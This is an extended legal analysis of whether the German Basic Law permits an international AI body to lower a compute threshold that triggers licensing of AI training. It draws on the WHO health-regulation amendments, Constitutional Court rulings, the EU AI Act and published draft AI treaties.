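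Cutting a threshold tenfold and bringing in a few more companies would probably apply the treaty if its mandate is precise and sets a minimum figure, while a thousandfold cut under a mandate to do what is "appropriate" would almost certainly change it. Lawyers could dispute most cases in between for years, so the procedure Germany uses in the meantime matters.

### Four ways to deal with a new annex

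A new threshold can bind Germany towards the other treaty parties, and it can separately bind companies in Germany. German institutions can take part in four ways under German law, but not all four ways produce both effects.

| Route | Who acts | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Bundestag, with the Bundesrat | Large changes and new powers for the body | Usually takes months |
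| Statutory regulation under a standing power in the act of approval | Government or a ministry | Frequent small changes | Parliament has little influence on each change |
| Bundestag decision | Bundestag | Steering Germany's vote in the body, or its objection afterwards | Creates no duties for companies |
| Objection under the treaty | Government | Gaining time for parliament | Leaves Germany outside the new rule |

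Germany has long used the second route for the 1957 European agreement on carrying dangerous goods by road, known as ADR. Its annexes contain detailed rules on packaging, labels and vehicles, including quantities below which many of the rules do not apply. The parties revise the annexes every two years. A proposed change counts as accepted unless a third of the parties, or five if a third is more than five, object within three months, so Germany cannot stop it alone. The German act of approval of 1969 allows the transport ministry to bring such changes into force by statutory regulation, without a Bundestag vote.

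Revising transport safety rules is probably the closest existing practice to moving an AI threshold. It works because the revisions are regular and mostly small, and their purpose has stayed the same. An AI body might change its threshold less often, but each change could bring a new group of companies under the rule.

The act of approval can also give the Bundestag a say over regulations. A 2015 paper by the Deutscher Bundestag's research service describes several models in German statutes. Some, such as a provision of the Telecommunications Act, require the Bundestag's express consent. Others treat its silence as consent once a deadline passes, or let it reject or alter the regulation. In the Lisbon ruling, the Court did not accept silence as approval when governments use a bridging clause. Whether it would accept silence for an annex change again depends on whether the change applies the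 treaty or changes it.

A Bundestag resolution takes less time than a statute and is more public than a regulation, so it suits the period before a vote in the treaty body. It cannot replace either of them in domestic law, because companies do not have to obey resolutions.

### The Health Regulations of 2024

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations bind 196 states, according to the Austrian health ministry's *Ausschussbegutachtung Nr. 80/AUA* (BMASGPK, 2026). They require governments to report outbreaks and to maintain certain capacities for detecting and responding to them. An amendment adopted by the World Health Assembly, the organisation's annual meeting of member states, takes effect for every state that does not object within a set period, so a government can acquire new duties without acting.

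On 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted a large package of amendments that introduced the term "pandemic emergency" and turned some options into duties. For instance, states must now keep informing the organisation about unclear health events, which was previously optional. The package also added clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause to the flow chart in Annex 2, which national authorities use to decide what they must report. This addition works like a threshold, even though it isn't a number, because it determines which events create a duty.

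The German act of 2007 that approved the regulations allows the government to put amendments into force by statutory regulation if they are not fundamental or if they concern technical details. In its bill to approve the package, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024* (2025), the government explained that it could not use this power because the amendments altered most of the articles and were therefore too comprehensive and too fundamental. They also concerned subjects of federal legislation, so Article 59(2) required a statute, and the Bundesrat had to consent because some of the rules concerned the administrative procedure of the Länder.

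The government reached a cautious result by counting the altered articles, which is a crude method. It worked for a package of this size but would be misleading for an AI threshold, where changing one line can matter more than fifty changes elsewhere. If the Assembly had altered only the flow chart, the government could plausibly have called that a technical detail, even though the change extends the duty to report.

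The statute then came too late for the international timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 | World Health Assembly adopts the amendments |
| 16 July 2025 | German cabinet approves the bill |
| 19 July 2025 | Period for objections ends |
| 15 August 2025 | Government sends the bill to the Bundesrat |
| 19 September 2025 | Amendments enter into force for states that did not object |
| 6 November 2025 | Bundestag passes the act |
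| 19 December 2025 | Bundesrat consents |
| 22 January 2026 | The act appears in the Federal Law Gazette |

The statute took about six months from the cabinet's decision to publication. Before that, the government needed more than a year to produce a bill, although an early federal election in February 2025 may explain part of the delay.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz responded to the gap by sending the bill to the Bundesrat as especially urgent, because the deadline for states had already passed. It is less clear what the government did in Geneva. The bill's explanatory memorandum mentions no German objection or reservation, and neither does the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Gesundheit* (2025), the health committee's report on the bill. Both documents describe the act as creating the conditions for Germany to be bound in international law, and under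 the bill, a later notice in the Gazette will give the date the amendments take effect for Germany. This wording suggests that the government did not consider Germany bound on 19 September.

That position would be sound if Germany had objected or entered a reservation in time. If it did neither, the new duties applied to Germany from September, before the Bundestag had held its first reading and while German authorities had no statute to act under. The Bundestag could in theory still have refused, but by then that would have put Germany in breach.

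Austria avoided this problem by lodging an objection to preserve its parliament's rights. Its ministry explains that the Austrian constitution requires parliament to approve such amendments. The ministry says it supports the amendments, and the government will withdraw the objection once parliament has approved them. Until then, the amendments do not bind Austria. The objection was still in place on 3 June 2026, the date of the ministry's letter, almost nine months after the amendments had entered into force elsewhere.

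Austria's method raises fewer constitutional problems, but its drawbacks would be greater for AI. Austria can still report outbreaks voluntarily during a long delay over a health rule, whereas a similar delay over a licensing threshold could let a company in Vienna lawfully train a model that its competitors could train only with a licence. The objection may also cause trouble within the European Union. The ministry notes that a Council decision asks member states to accept the health amendments without reservation where the Union has common rules on the subject.

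The German parties argued about sovereignty rather than timing. In the health committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD, the Greens and Die Linke supported the bill, and the AfD voted against it. The AfD criticised the Director-General's greater power to declare emergencies and recommend measures. The governing parties replied that the regulations define these recommendations as non-binding advice, and that all difficult decisions affecting fundamental rights would stay in Germany. That answer is convincing on health, but supporters of an AI body with binding thresholds could not give it.

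The AfD later asked how the Bundestag and the Bundesrat would take part if the World Health Organization updated its definition of misinformation. The Bundesregierung (2026) answered that the regulations contain no mechanism for reviewing or punishing misinformation, and that Germany gives up no sovereignty through them. It addressed parliament's role in future updates only by referring to its earlier remark that every government bill must be compatible with the Basic Law. The answer does not cover the most likely case, an update that the government considers too minor to require a bill.

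### Two orders that decide very little

Opponents of the health amendments went to the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) twice, but it never ruled on the substance. The court received the first complaint in June 2023, while governments were still negotiating. The complainant feared that the organisation would gain legislative and executive power and could override the decisions of sovereign states. In its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2023), the court refused to accept the complaint for decision and noted that many people had sent in nearly identical ones based on a free online template.

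The judges held on 15 September 2023 that the complainant had nothing to challenge because there was no act of approval yet. Some of the CETA complaints had faced the same obstacle. A voter can challenge such an act once the Bundestag and the Bundesrat have finished with it, even before the Federal President signs it. The complaint also did not examine the draft articles individually or show what effect each might have in Germany.

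The next complaint reached the Court on 20 August 2025, again before the Bundestag had voted. The act was in force by the time the judges decided on 27 March 2026, so they no longer relied on there being no act to challenge. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2026) rejects the complaint because the complainants had not explained how the act affected them personally, presently and directly, or shown that Germany had transferred powers to the organisation in a way that the Basic Law forbids.

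These orders establish when a voter may complain and how much work a complaint requires. They do not settle whether the Health Regulations transfer sovereign powers at all, whether Germany may accept new duties by staying silent, or whether the government may leave a gap between international and domestic effect. Citing them as approval of the procedure would therefore be wrong. A company facing a new AI threshold would at least find it much easier than a voter to show that the rule affected it directly.

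The rule on timing makes annex changes hard to challenge. If the government accepts a change by silence, there is no new act to contest. A complainant would have to challenge the government's failure to object, or wait for the German regulation that puts the new figure into force.

### When a minister goes beyond the power

On 2 December 2026, in a case about manure and fertiliser, the Court made it riskier for parliament to rely on regulations. A regulation in force since 2018 had required larger farms to record how much nitrogen and phosphorus entered and left them each year. In July 2025 Agriculture Minister Alois Rainer repealed it without involving the Bundestag, saying this would save farms about €18 million a year in paperwork.

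The Green group in the Bundestag sued in a dispute between state organs (case 2 BvE 15/25). It argued that the Fertiliser Act required the ministry to have such a regulation and to send any change to the Bundestag first, so that the Bundestag could alter or reject it. The minister had consulted the interior and justice ministries, which saw no need to involve parliament.

The Second Senate held the case inadmissible by five votes to three. dpa-AFX's *Karlsruhe weist Grünen-Klage gegen Minister Rainer ab* (2026) reports the reasons that the presiding judge, Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, gave in court. Article 80 sets requirements only for the statute that empowers a minister and mentions no right of the Bundestag against the minister. The Bundestag therefore has no constitutional right to make the government keep within a statutory power. Kaufhold conceded that Article 80 was meant to separate powers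 more strictly than in the Weimar Republic, but saw no need for a right to sue, because the Bundestag can always respond to a regulation directly by passing a statute.

The majority also noted that a quarter of the Members can still ask the Court to review the regulation itself. But according to taz's *Düngerecht*, the Greens and Die Linke together have fewer seats than that, and the Greens refuse to sue with the AfD. The Court did not decide whether the minister had broken the Fertiliser Act.

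Justice Astrid Wallrabenstein dissented and would have upheld the Greens' claim. She argued that Article 80 serves the separation of powers and that ministers may not claim unwritten powers to regulate. In her view, the case concerned whether the minister had followed the prescribed procedure, not whether the regulation's content stayed within the statute. This seems the better reading of the second complaint. The Fertiliser Act had given the Bundestag a chance to intervene before the repeal, and a right to pass a new statute afterwards is not a full substitute, especially for the opposition.

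For an AI treaty, the ruling weakens a safeguard that parliament might write into the act of approval. The act could allow a minister to put lower thresholds into force only if they are not fundamental and the Bundestag has had a chance to reject them. If the minister ignored either condition, a parliamentary group could no longer rely on Article 80 in a dispute between state organs, and the government's majority in the Bundestag would rarely want to act against its own minister.

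The minister might instead refuse to adopt a lower threshold, or repeal one, as Rainer repealed the farm rule. An opposition group that wanted stricter control of AI would have the same difficulty. The other parties to the treaty could complain that Germany was in breach, but the group could not force the minister to act.

The majority's reasoning nevertheless leaves room to treat some regulations differently. Kaufhold contrasted regulations with the budget, international treaties and deployments of the armed forces abroad. In those areas the government can create a fait accompli that undermines the Bundestag's rights, so the Basic Law reserves decisions to parliament. A regulation that enacts a new treaty threshold belongs partly to both groups. It is issued under Article 80, but it may rest on an international commitment that the Bundestag cannot undo by statute without breaching the treaty.

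A parliamentary group could therefore argue that the minister had violated Article 59(2) by using a regulation to accept a change that needed an act of approval. The government would answer that the group was only alleging misuse of a statutory power, and that the December ruling does not allow such a complaint. The judges would have to decide whether the new figure applied the treaty or changed it before ruling on whether the group may sue. Nobody has yet tested the group's argument, but it follows fairly naturally from Kaufhold's contrast. Without it, the government could avoid Article 59(2) by calling every treaty change a regulation.

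Companies would depend less on it. A German court can decline to apply a regulation that exceeds the statute behind it, without asking the Constitutional Court first. A company in Munich could challenge the new licensing duty and argue that the minister had no power to impose it, even if the Bundestag had not complained. The December ruling mainly harms people who have no licence at stake but think parliament should have voted.

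### How independent the experts may be

Parliament's original consent also has to cover the kind of body that will decide. Treaty negotiators may want scientists rather than diplomats to set an AI threshold, free from government instructions. They could not rely on the Maastricht exception for an independent central bank, but the Court's Banking Union judgment of 30 July 2019 showed how an independent authority outside monetary policy can be lawful.

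After the financial crisis, the European Union gave the European Central Bank (ECB) the task of supervising the euro area's large banks. It also created a board that plans how to wind up failing banks, and a fund to help pay for this. The ECB and the board act independently of governments, and so do the national authorities when they carry out these tasks. The complainants argued that the treaties did not cover the new powers and that German voters had lost control over bank supervision.

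The headnotes to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 July 2019* (2019) require a minimum of democratic legitimation and oversight for independent bodies. Under the headnotes, effective judicial review can make up for a limited loss of influence, as can oversight rights that let parliament influence the authority and amend or repeal its legal basis. In banking supervision, for example, national parliaments can put written questions to the European Central Bank and invite a member of its supervisory board to a discussion.

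The Court upheld the system on condition that the authorities interpret their powers strictly, a condition stated in the title of its press release, *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union* (2019). It found no violation of constitutional identity. DW's *European banking union ruled constitutional* (2019) reports that the judges thought it pivotal that national regulators kept broad authority. They had more doubts about the winding-up arrangements, which they accepted only if the board kept strictly to the limits of its tasks and powers.

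The European Central Bank (ECB) generally supervises a bank directly if its assets exceed €30 billion, and national authorities mostly supervise smaller ones. The EU's legislature set this threshold in the regulation itself, so the ECB cannot bring more banks under its direct supervision by lowering it. An AI body that licensed companies directly and controlled its own threshold could expand its supervision by lowering it. Each reduction would move some companies from German supervision to its own, until the national authority that the judges had considered pivotal had little left to supervise.

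This makes the Banking Union judgment a mixed precedent for an expert AI body. It shows that the Basic Law does not forbid such a body merely because its members would be independent. But the controls that the Court counted in favour of the banking system would be weaker for an international AI body. It might have no court above it, and no parliament could amend its legal basis on its own, since that takes all the parties to the treaty or whatever majority the treaty requires. The Bundestag could question the experts if the treaty allowed it, and as a last resort it could press the government to leave the treaty.

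Negotiators can respond by giving the experts less to decide. Scientists might determine which training runs pass a test described in the treaty, while a committee of government representatives sets the threshold. Alternatively, the experts could propose a threshold that takes effect unless the governments reject it. Either version would leave the experts independent in their scientific judgement and give the Bundestag a minister to question about the result.

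## What an international AI body would have to satisfy

One movable AI threshold already applies in Germany, under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing the models for dangers and reporting serious incidents. In the text in force since 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although a company may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

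Under the same article, the Commission must amend the figure by delegated act when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under a power in EU legislation, much as a German minister issues a statutory regulation. According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission must first consult experts from every member state. The new figure takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. Either can also revoke the power at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either opposes this. The amendments of July 2026, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes, extended some of the Act's deadlines but did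 not change the figure.

The Constitutional Court would probably object to little here. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets delegated acts change only non-essential parts of a law. The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, which is close to what Article 80 of the Basic Law requires when a law delegates power to German ministers. But the Bundestag does not vote on a new figure, and Germany cannot block one alone, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object.

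A licensing treaty would go much further than the AI Act. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes models that serve only scientific research, development work before a model reaches the market, and systems for exclusively military use. A company in Munich therefore needs no licence to train a model of any size. People who draft AI treaties mostly expect their thresholds to fall, but the Act's threshold for systemic risk could rise as ordinary models grow, because the European Commission defines systemic risks as those of the most advanced models at any given time.

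### Treaty drafts in which a body moves the threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which name a training threshold. Those four would ban training at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that governments would periodically revise the thresholds under such proposals, because better algorithms reduce the computation a given model needs.

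Under an early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold, and a future agency would adjust it. The articles on thresholds do not specify a majority for either step. German judges would notice this gap, because in the Maastricht case they held that a clause specifying no institution, procedure or majority conferred no power.

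The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a much more detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures.

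An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern this agreement. "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members." The Council appoints a Director-General, who runs a technical body and may change a threshold immediately if inaction poses a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either country can veto it.

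Germany would have no vote on any of this. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and expect the Council to grow, so a negotiated treaty could look quite different. As written, though, the draft would probably fail in Karlsruhe on several grounds:

- It sets no minimum for the thresholds, so the Bundestag could not know the strictest rule it was accepting.
- The Council can amend the main text by its own consensus. Other parties may only make recommendations. This comes very close to a competence to decide on its own competences.
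- Training above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Article 24(1) of the Basic Law allows transfers to international organisations, not to the officials of foreign states.
- The Council also settles disputes, and the draft provides no court.

A related draft, *Article III*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by the parties for two years. The Director-General has the same emergency power. After thirty days, the Council has 24 hours to reach consensus before deciding by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members form a quorum, so six votes could set a threshold for every party. Germany could vote only while it held an elected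 seat.

In this version, amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance, but Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It* treats silence as acceptance, so an amendment that the Council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. Germany's act on the 2024 health amendments took about six months from cabinet to publication. The government would therefore have to reject each recommended amendment as a precaution, or risk binding Germany before the Bundestag had voted. Tightening the general rule would also be easier than exempting anyone from it, since Article IV requires two thirds of the Council for an exemption.

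### Where governments stand in late 2026

By early December 2026 governments had not begun to negotiate a body with binding powers over AI thresholds. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and launched a commission of heads of state and company executives. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the commission's task as practical rather than regulatory. Annalena Baerbock, the former German foreign minister and then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among its 193 members was "almost impossible".

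The most relevant initiative is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It asks UN members to explore creating a body that would write standards, help check compliance and convene governments once AI models reach certain levels of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including Chancellor Friedrich Merz but not the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France. The call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected, in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that a worldwide agreement would take years, while governments could enforce existing laws now.

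The United States is the main obstacle to an international AI body. In the Security Council, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator, while France asked for an international framework and China for stronger rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China accepts oversight within the UN and that Singapore's foreign minister suggested a framework convention like the one on climate change. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

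In November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

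The institution that Merz endorsed would need little from the Bundestag, because a threshold that only triggers a meeting creates no duties for companies and transfers no sovereign powers. A framework convention would also suit the Basic Law fairly well. Governments added binding emission targets to the climate convention through a separate protocol, which each state had to ratify. The constitutional difficulty would begin if governments later made the threshold binding and let the institution change it.

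### An invented treaty and three moves

Under a hypothetical treaty, Germany and about fifty other countries, many of them outside the European Union, require a licence for using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A treaty body may move this threshold anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ if agreed tests show that smaller models give substantial help in making biological weapons. The treaty does not change the AI Act's threshold. No German court has ruled on such a treaty, so the conclusions below are inferences from the rulings on the Union, NATO, trade and patents.

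The time that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need to reach each figure helps show whom it would affect. Scher and colleagues estimate that these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and together they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed they would need 200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, 20 years for 10²⁵, two years for 10²⁴ and 73 days for 10²³.

**The body lowers the threshold to 10²⁵.** This probably counts as applying the treaty. When the Bundestag approved the treaty, it knew the threshold could fall even further, and the body is settling a factual question under a stated test. The new licensing duty would still reach only companies with very large data centres. An opponent could argue that the tests did not support the cut, but that would mean the body had misused its power, not that it lacked the power. The PSPP judgment blurred this distinction by treating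 missing reasons as a breach of mandate, so the body would be wise to explain its decisions even when it stays within the range.

**If the body lowered the threshold to 10²³**, it would exceed its powers, however good its evidence, because that figure is a tenth of the treaty's minimum. A breach of a numerical limit is about as manifest as a breach can be. It would probably be structurally significant too, since the body could lawfully reach that figure only after a treaty amendment, which the Bundestag would have to approve by statute. The cut would also bring in new kinds of people, because a university institute with a good grant could then need a licence.

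**The body replaces the threshold with a capability test.** Companies would need a licence for any model that could give substantial help with biological weapons, whatever its size. Supporters could say this serves the treaty's purpose better, because computation is only a rough measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

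That difficulty is also the main legal objection. A company can calculate in advance whether training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, but it might learn that its model fails a capability test only after it has finished training without a licence. The change would also require the body's evaluators to judge each model instead of setting one threshold for all of them. A power to adjust a number between two limits hardly covers such judgements, even if the test would exempt some large but harmless models, so the Bundestag would probably have to vote again.

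The same biological weapons test raises no constitutional problem if the body uses it only as a reason for choosing a figure within the range. Negotiators who want to license by capability can include both rules in the original treaty, as the EU did in the AI Act, so that parliament can consider them.

### Four ways to give the body's decisions effect

The answers also depend on whom the decision binds and how the body votes. The body decides by majority in the first three designs and needs every member's agreement in the fourth.

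| | Binds companies directly | Binds states by majority | Binds states by majority, with a right to object | Binds states by unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely basis in the Basic Law | Article 24(1), with Article 59(2) | Article 59(2), perhaps Article 24(1) as well | Article 59(2) | Article 59(2) |
| Majority for approving the treaty | Votes cast, or two thirds of all Members if the treaty has close ties to the EU | Votes cast, unless a court sees a transfer with close ties to the EU | Votes cast | Votes cast |
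| Bundestag's task if the threshold moves to 10²⁵ | No vote, but it must keep monitoring the body | None if the act of approval lets a ministry adopt the figure, otherwise a statute | The same, and deciding in time whether to ask for an objection | The same, ideally after a decision on Germany's vote |
| At 10²³ | Statute approving a treaty amendment. Until then, press the government to oppose the change | The same | The same, with an objection in the meantime | Statute before Germany's delegate agrees |
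| At a capability test | Probably the same as at 10²³ | Probably the same as at 10²³ | Probably the same as at 10²³ | Probably the same as at 10²³ |
| Likeliest ground of challenge | Blanket authorisation, or too little judicial protection | The ministry's regulation exceeds the act of approval | The government's silence replaced a statute under Article 59(2) | The government agreed to more than the act of approval covers |

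Giving the body's decisions direct effect is the riskiest design. It clearly transfers sovereign powers, so the ban on blanket authorisations applies in full and, under Solange II, the treaty would have to provide for an independent court. A voter could challenge the act of approval under Article 38 before the treaty took effect. The advantage of direct effect is that a lower threshold would apply everywhere on the same day.

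If the decision binds only states, a German authority must implement it, and a German court can review what that authority does. This solves most of the problem of judicial protection but not the problem of democracy. A complainant could argue that an outvoted country has little real freedom to refuse the new figure, citing the Constitutional Court's doubts about CETA's Joint Committee, which could not bind companies either. The Court might well extend the limits to such a rule.

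A right to object answers much of this criticism, because Germany would then be bound only by changes it had accepted. But the right does not give the body a power that the treaty withholds. If the body announced 10²³ and no government objected, the other parties might treat the silence as agreement. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Germany could invoke a violation of its constitution against them only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. The government would do better to object at once and then ask the Bundestag for a statute.

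Unanimity is the safest design for the Bundestag but the least useful one for controlling AI. A German delegate with a veto can follow parliament's instructions, and the NATO ruling allows governments some freedom to develop a treaty by consensus. But the UN talks on autonomous weapons also work by consensus, so a single country can block a stronger agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that most of the 128 countries supported work towards a new treaty in November 2026, but they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

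The table gives the minimum majority needed for approval. The government might still seek two thirds of both chambers if there is any doubt about the treaty's ties to the Union, because the Constitutional Court voided the first act on the Unified Patent Court over this point. An opposition holding a third of the seats could then block a treaty that needed only an ordinary majority.

### Speed and secrecy

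Speed is the most common reason for giving such a body wide powers. The Director-General in both American drafts could act within hours, whereas the AI Act allows three to six months for objections, and Germany's act on the health amendments appeared almost twenty months after the World Health Assembly adopted them. But in October 2008 the Bundestag and Bundesrat passed a bank rescue law within five days of the cabinet's decision. Parliament could act as quickly on AI if the government had a bill ready and the main parties agreed, though nobody can promise that for every new threshold.

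Temporary measures fit the Basic Law better than permanent emergency powers. In the invented treaty, the body could lower the threshold to 10²⁴ overnight without a new vote in Berlin, because that is within its range. The negotiators could add an emergency range, for instance one that allows a threshold as low as 10²³ for a non-renewable period of thirty days. Members of the Bundestag would then know the worst case when they approved the treaty. Thirty days would give governments time to meet and parliament time to debate, though it would not permanently stop a determined company.

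Secret evidence, such as a test showing that a fairly small model can help design a pathogen, is harder to accommodate. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body give the parties only a summary of its evaluations, while the United States and China receive all its information for their own checks. A German minister would then have to defend a licensing duty in the Bundestag using evidence that the United States and China had seen but the minister had not.

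A small committee could read the evidence on behalf of the whole Bundestag, but the Constitutional Court has limited the use of such committees. In February 2012 it held that a panel of nine Members could not take most of the urgent decisions about the euro rescue fund, although it accepted the panel for bond purchases that would fail if they became known beforehand. By analogy, a panel could probably examine the secret tests. The full chamber should still decide whether Germany accepts a lower threshold wherever the treaty or the act of approval requires a vote, since the threshold will be public.

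### Penalties, research and the armed forces

Criminal penalties need the most careful drafting. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* requires each party to punish forbidden AI research severely enough to deter it, and to change its statutes if necessary. Article 103(2) of the Basic Law allows punishment only if a law defined the offence before the act. The ruling on the Beef Labelling Act would be a further obstacle to any prison sentence that depended on a figure other states could change by majority vote.

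The Bundestag can easily avoid this problem by writing a fixed figure, such as 10²⁶, into the criminal statute and enforcing any lower threshold through administrative orders and ordinary fines under German law. It could also punish anyone who continues training after a German authority has ordered them to stop. Deterrence would be weaker between the two figures, at least until the Bundestag updates the statute.

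Limits on research are harder to justify than limits on business. The AI Act exempts models used only for research, so a treaty that licensed all training might be the first rule to require German scientists to seek permission for a model of a certain size. The American drafts would also restrict some research on AI methods, and their Director-General could change which research is forbidden as quickly as the thresholds. That power would be much harder to defend in Germany than an adjustable threshold, because it concerns the content of research and can't be limited with a number.

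Exempting universities would reduce the conflict, but companies could then move their training runs into university partnerships. A lighter procedure, such as registration below 10²⁵ and a licence only above it, would probably be the better compromise.

The AI Act leaves out armies, while Miotti's draft would cover both civilian and military systems. A treaty that covered the Bundeswehr would probably be lawful, since Germany has accepted international limits on its weapons before, including its renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Lisbon ruling reserves decisions on deploying troops for the Bundestag, but licensing the training of a model is not such a decision. Exempting armies would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would let any government continue a banned training run under its defence ministry.

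Scher and colleagues would allow one state, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities that are developing superintelligence, including in the territory of another party. The other parties promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation or to retaliate. Germany would thus agree in advance not to retaliate for such a strike on a data centre in Bavaria. The Bundestag also could not transfer its power to decide whether German troops take part in a strike. A German government would presumably insist on leaving this article out, which would weaken the deterrence that the draft relies on.

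### The duty to protect life and openness to other countries

The considerations so far mostly count against the body, but the Basic Law also contains reasons for letting Germany join. Article 2(2) protects life and physical integrity, and the Constitutional Court has held since 1975 that the state must actively protect people against threats from others. Kalkar applied similar reasoning to a technology whose risks nobody could fully predict. If a model trained abroad could help someone cause a pandemic, German law alone could not protect Germans from that risk.

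The Court made a comparable point about climate change in 2021, when it held that Germany must also seek an international solution because it cannot solve the problem alone. That ruling rested partly on Article 20a, which protects the natural foundations of life, so it does not apply directly to AI. The Basic Law's preamble commits Germany to serving world peace, and Article 24(2) lets it accept limits on its sovereign powers in a system of collective security. Supporters might place an AI treaty under that provision and ask the Court for the leniency it showed toward NATO. Their argument would be stronger for a treaty about weapons than for one that mainly licenses companies.

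Critics can reply that, by this reasoning, a great enough danger would justify almost anything. The European Central Bank's bond purchases also had an important aim, but in 2020 the Court objected that the bank had cited that aim without weighing the costs. The duty to protect also does not oblige Germany to accept any particular treaty, because the Court lets the legislature choose the means and intervenes only against evident failures.

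The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The danger to life is a strong argument that a licensing duty does not restrict companies or researchers too much. It is a weaker argument that the body had the power to impose the duty, because a good purpose does not show that parliament consented. It still carries some weight on that question, since judges could read a flexible clause more generously if a rigid one would leave people unprotected. But it cannot justify a transfer that violates Article 79(3).

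### Safeguards in the treaty text and their costs

Negotiators can reduce the constitutional risk a great deal, but every safeguard makes the treaty slower or easier to evade.

Limiting the threshold to a fixed range protects the Bundestag best because the worst case is known, but the range will become outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a body that started at 10²⁶ operations would reach the bottom of a hundredfold range in a little over four years. It would then need a treaty amendment to lower the threshold further, just as small models became dangerous. A wider range would last longer but would let the body extend the licensing duty to universities without a new vote. Negotiators could instead keep the range narrow and let the power to change the threshold expire after five years unless the parties renew it. Germany should renew by an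 express vote, since the Constitutional Court did not accept the Bundestag's silence as consent to bridging decisions.

Stated criteria for moving the threshold let parliament foresee why it might change and let a court check changes against them. But the criteria can fail to cover new dangers. A body that may act only on evidence about biological weapons could not respond to models that break into computer networks, which was one of the concerns behind the September 2026 call. Adding a general clause for "other serious risks" would close the gap but bring back much of the vagueness. A list of named dangers that governments can extend only by amendment is legally safer, although it will sometimes be out of date.

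After the PSPP judgment, an international AI body would benefit from publishing reasons that weigh the side effects of its decisions. Preparing them takes time, and opponents can use them in a lawsuit. Some of the evidence would have to stay in a confidential annex, which a court or a parliamentary panel could read. The body could publish short reasons with an urgent change and full ones within thirty days, but judges might be sceptical of a justification written after the decision.

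**Advance notice** to parliaments would prevent a repeat of the health amendments, which took effect for other countries before the Bundestag had debated them. Three months would match the basic period in the AI Act. However, companies might hurry to start large training runs before the new threshold applied. The treaty could prevent this by applying the threshold to every run that began after the notice. Companies would then have to pause because of a proposal that might still fail, so the body would need a deadline for its final decision.

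A **right to object** gives the strongest protection against being outvoted, but it also does the most damage to the treaty, because developers could move their training runs to whichever country had objected. To limit the damage, an objection could suspend the change for only, say, nine months, long enough for the Bundestag to pass a statute. Germany would then have to accept the threshold or leave the treaty. During the suspension, Germany could require companies to report their large runs. But a right that expires protects parliament less, and judges might see the choice between accepting and leaving as little better than a majority vote.

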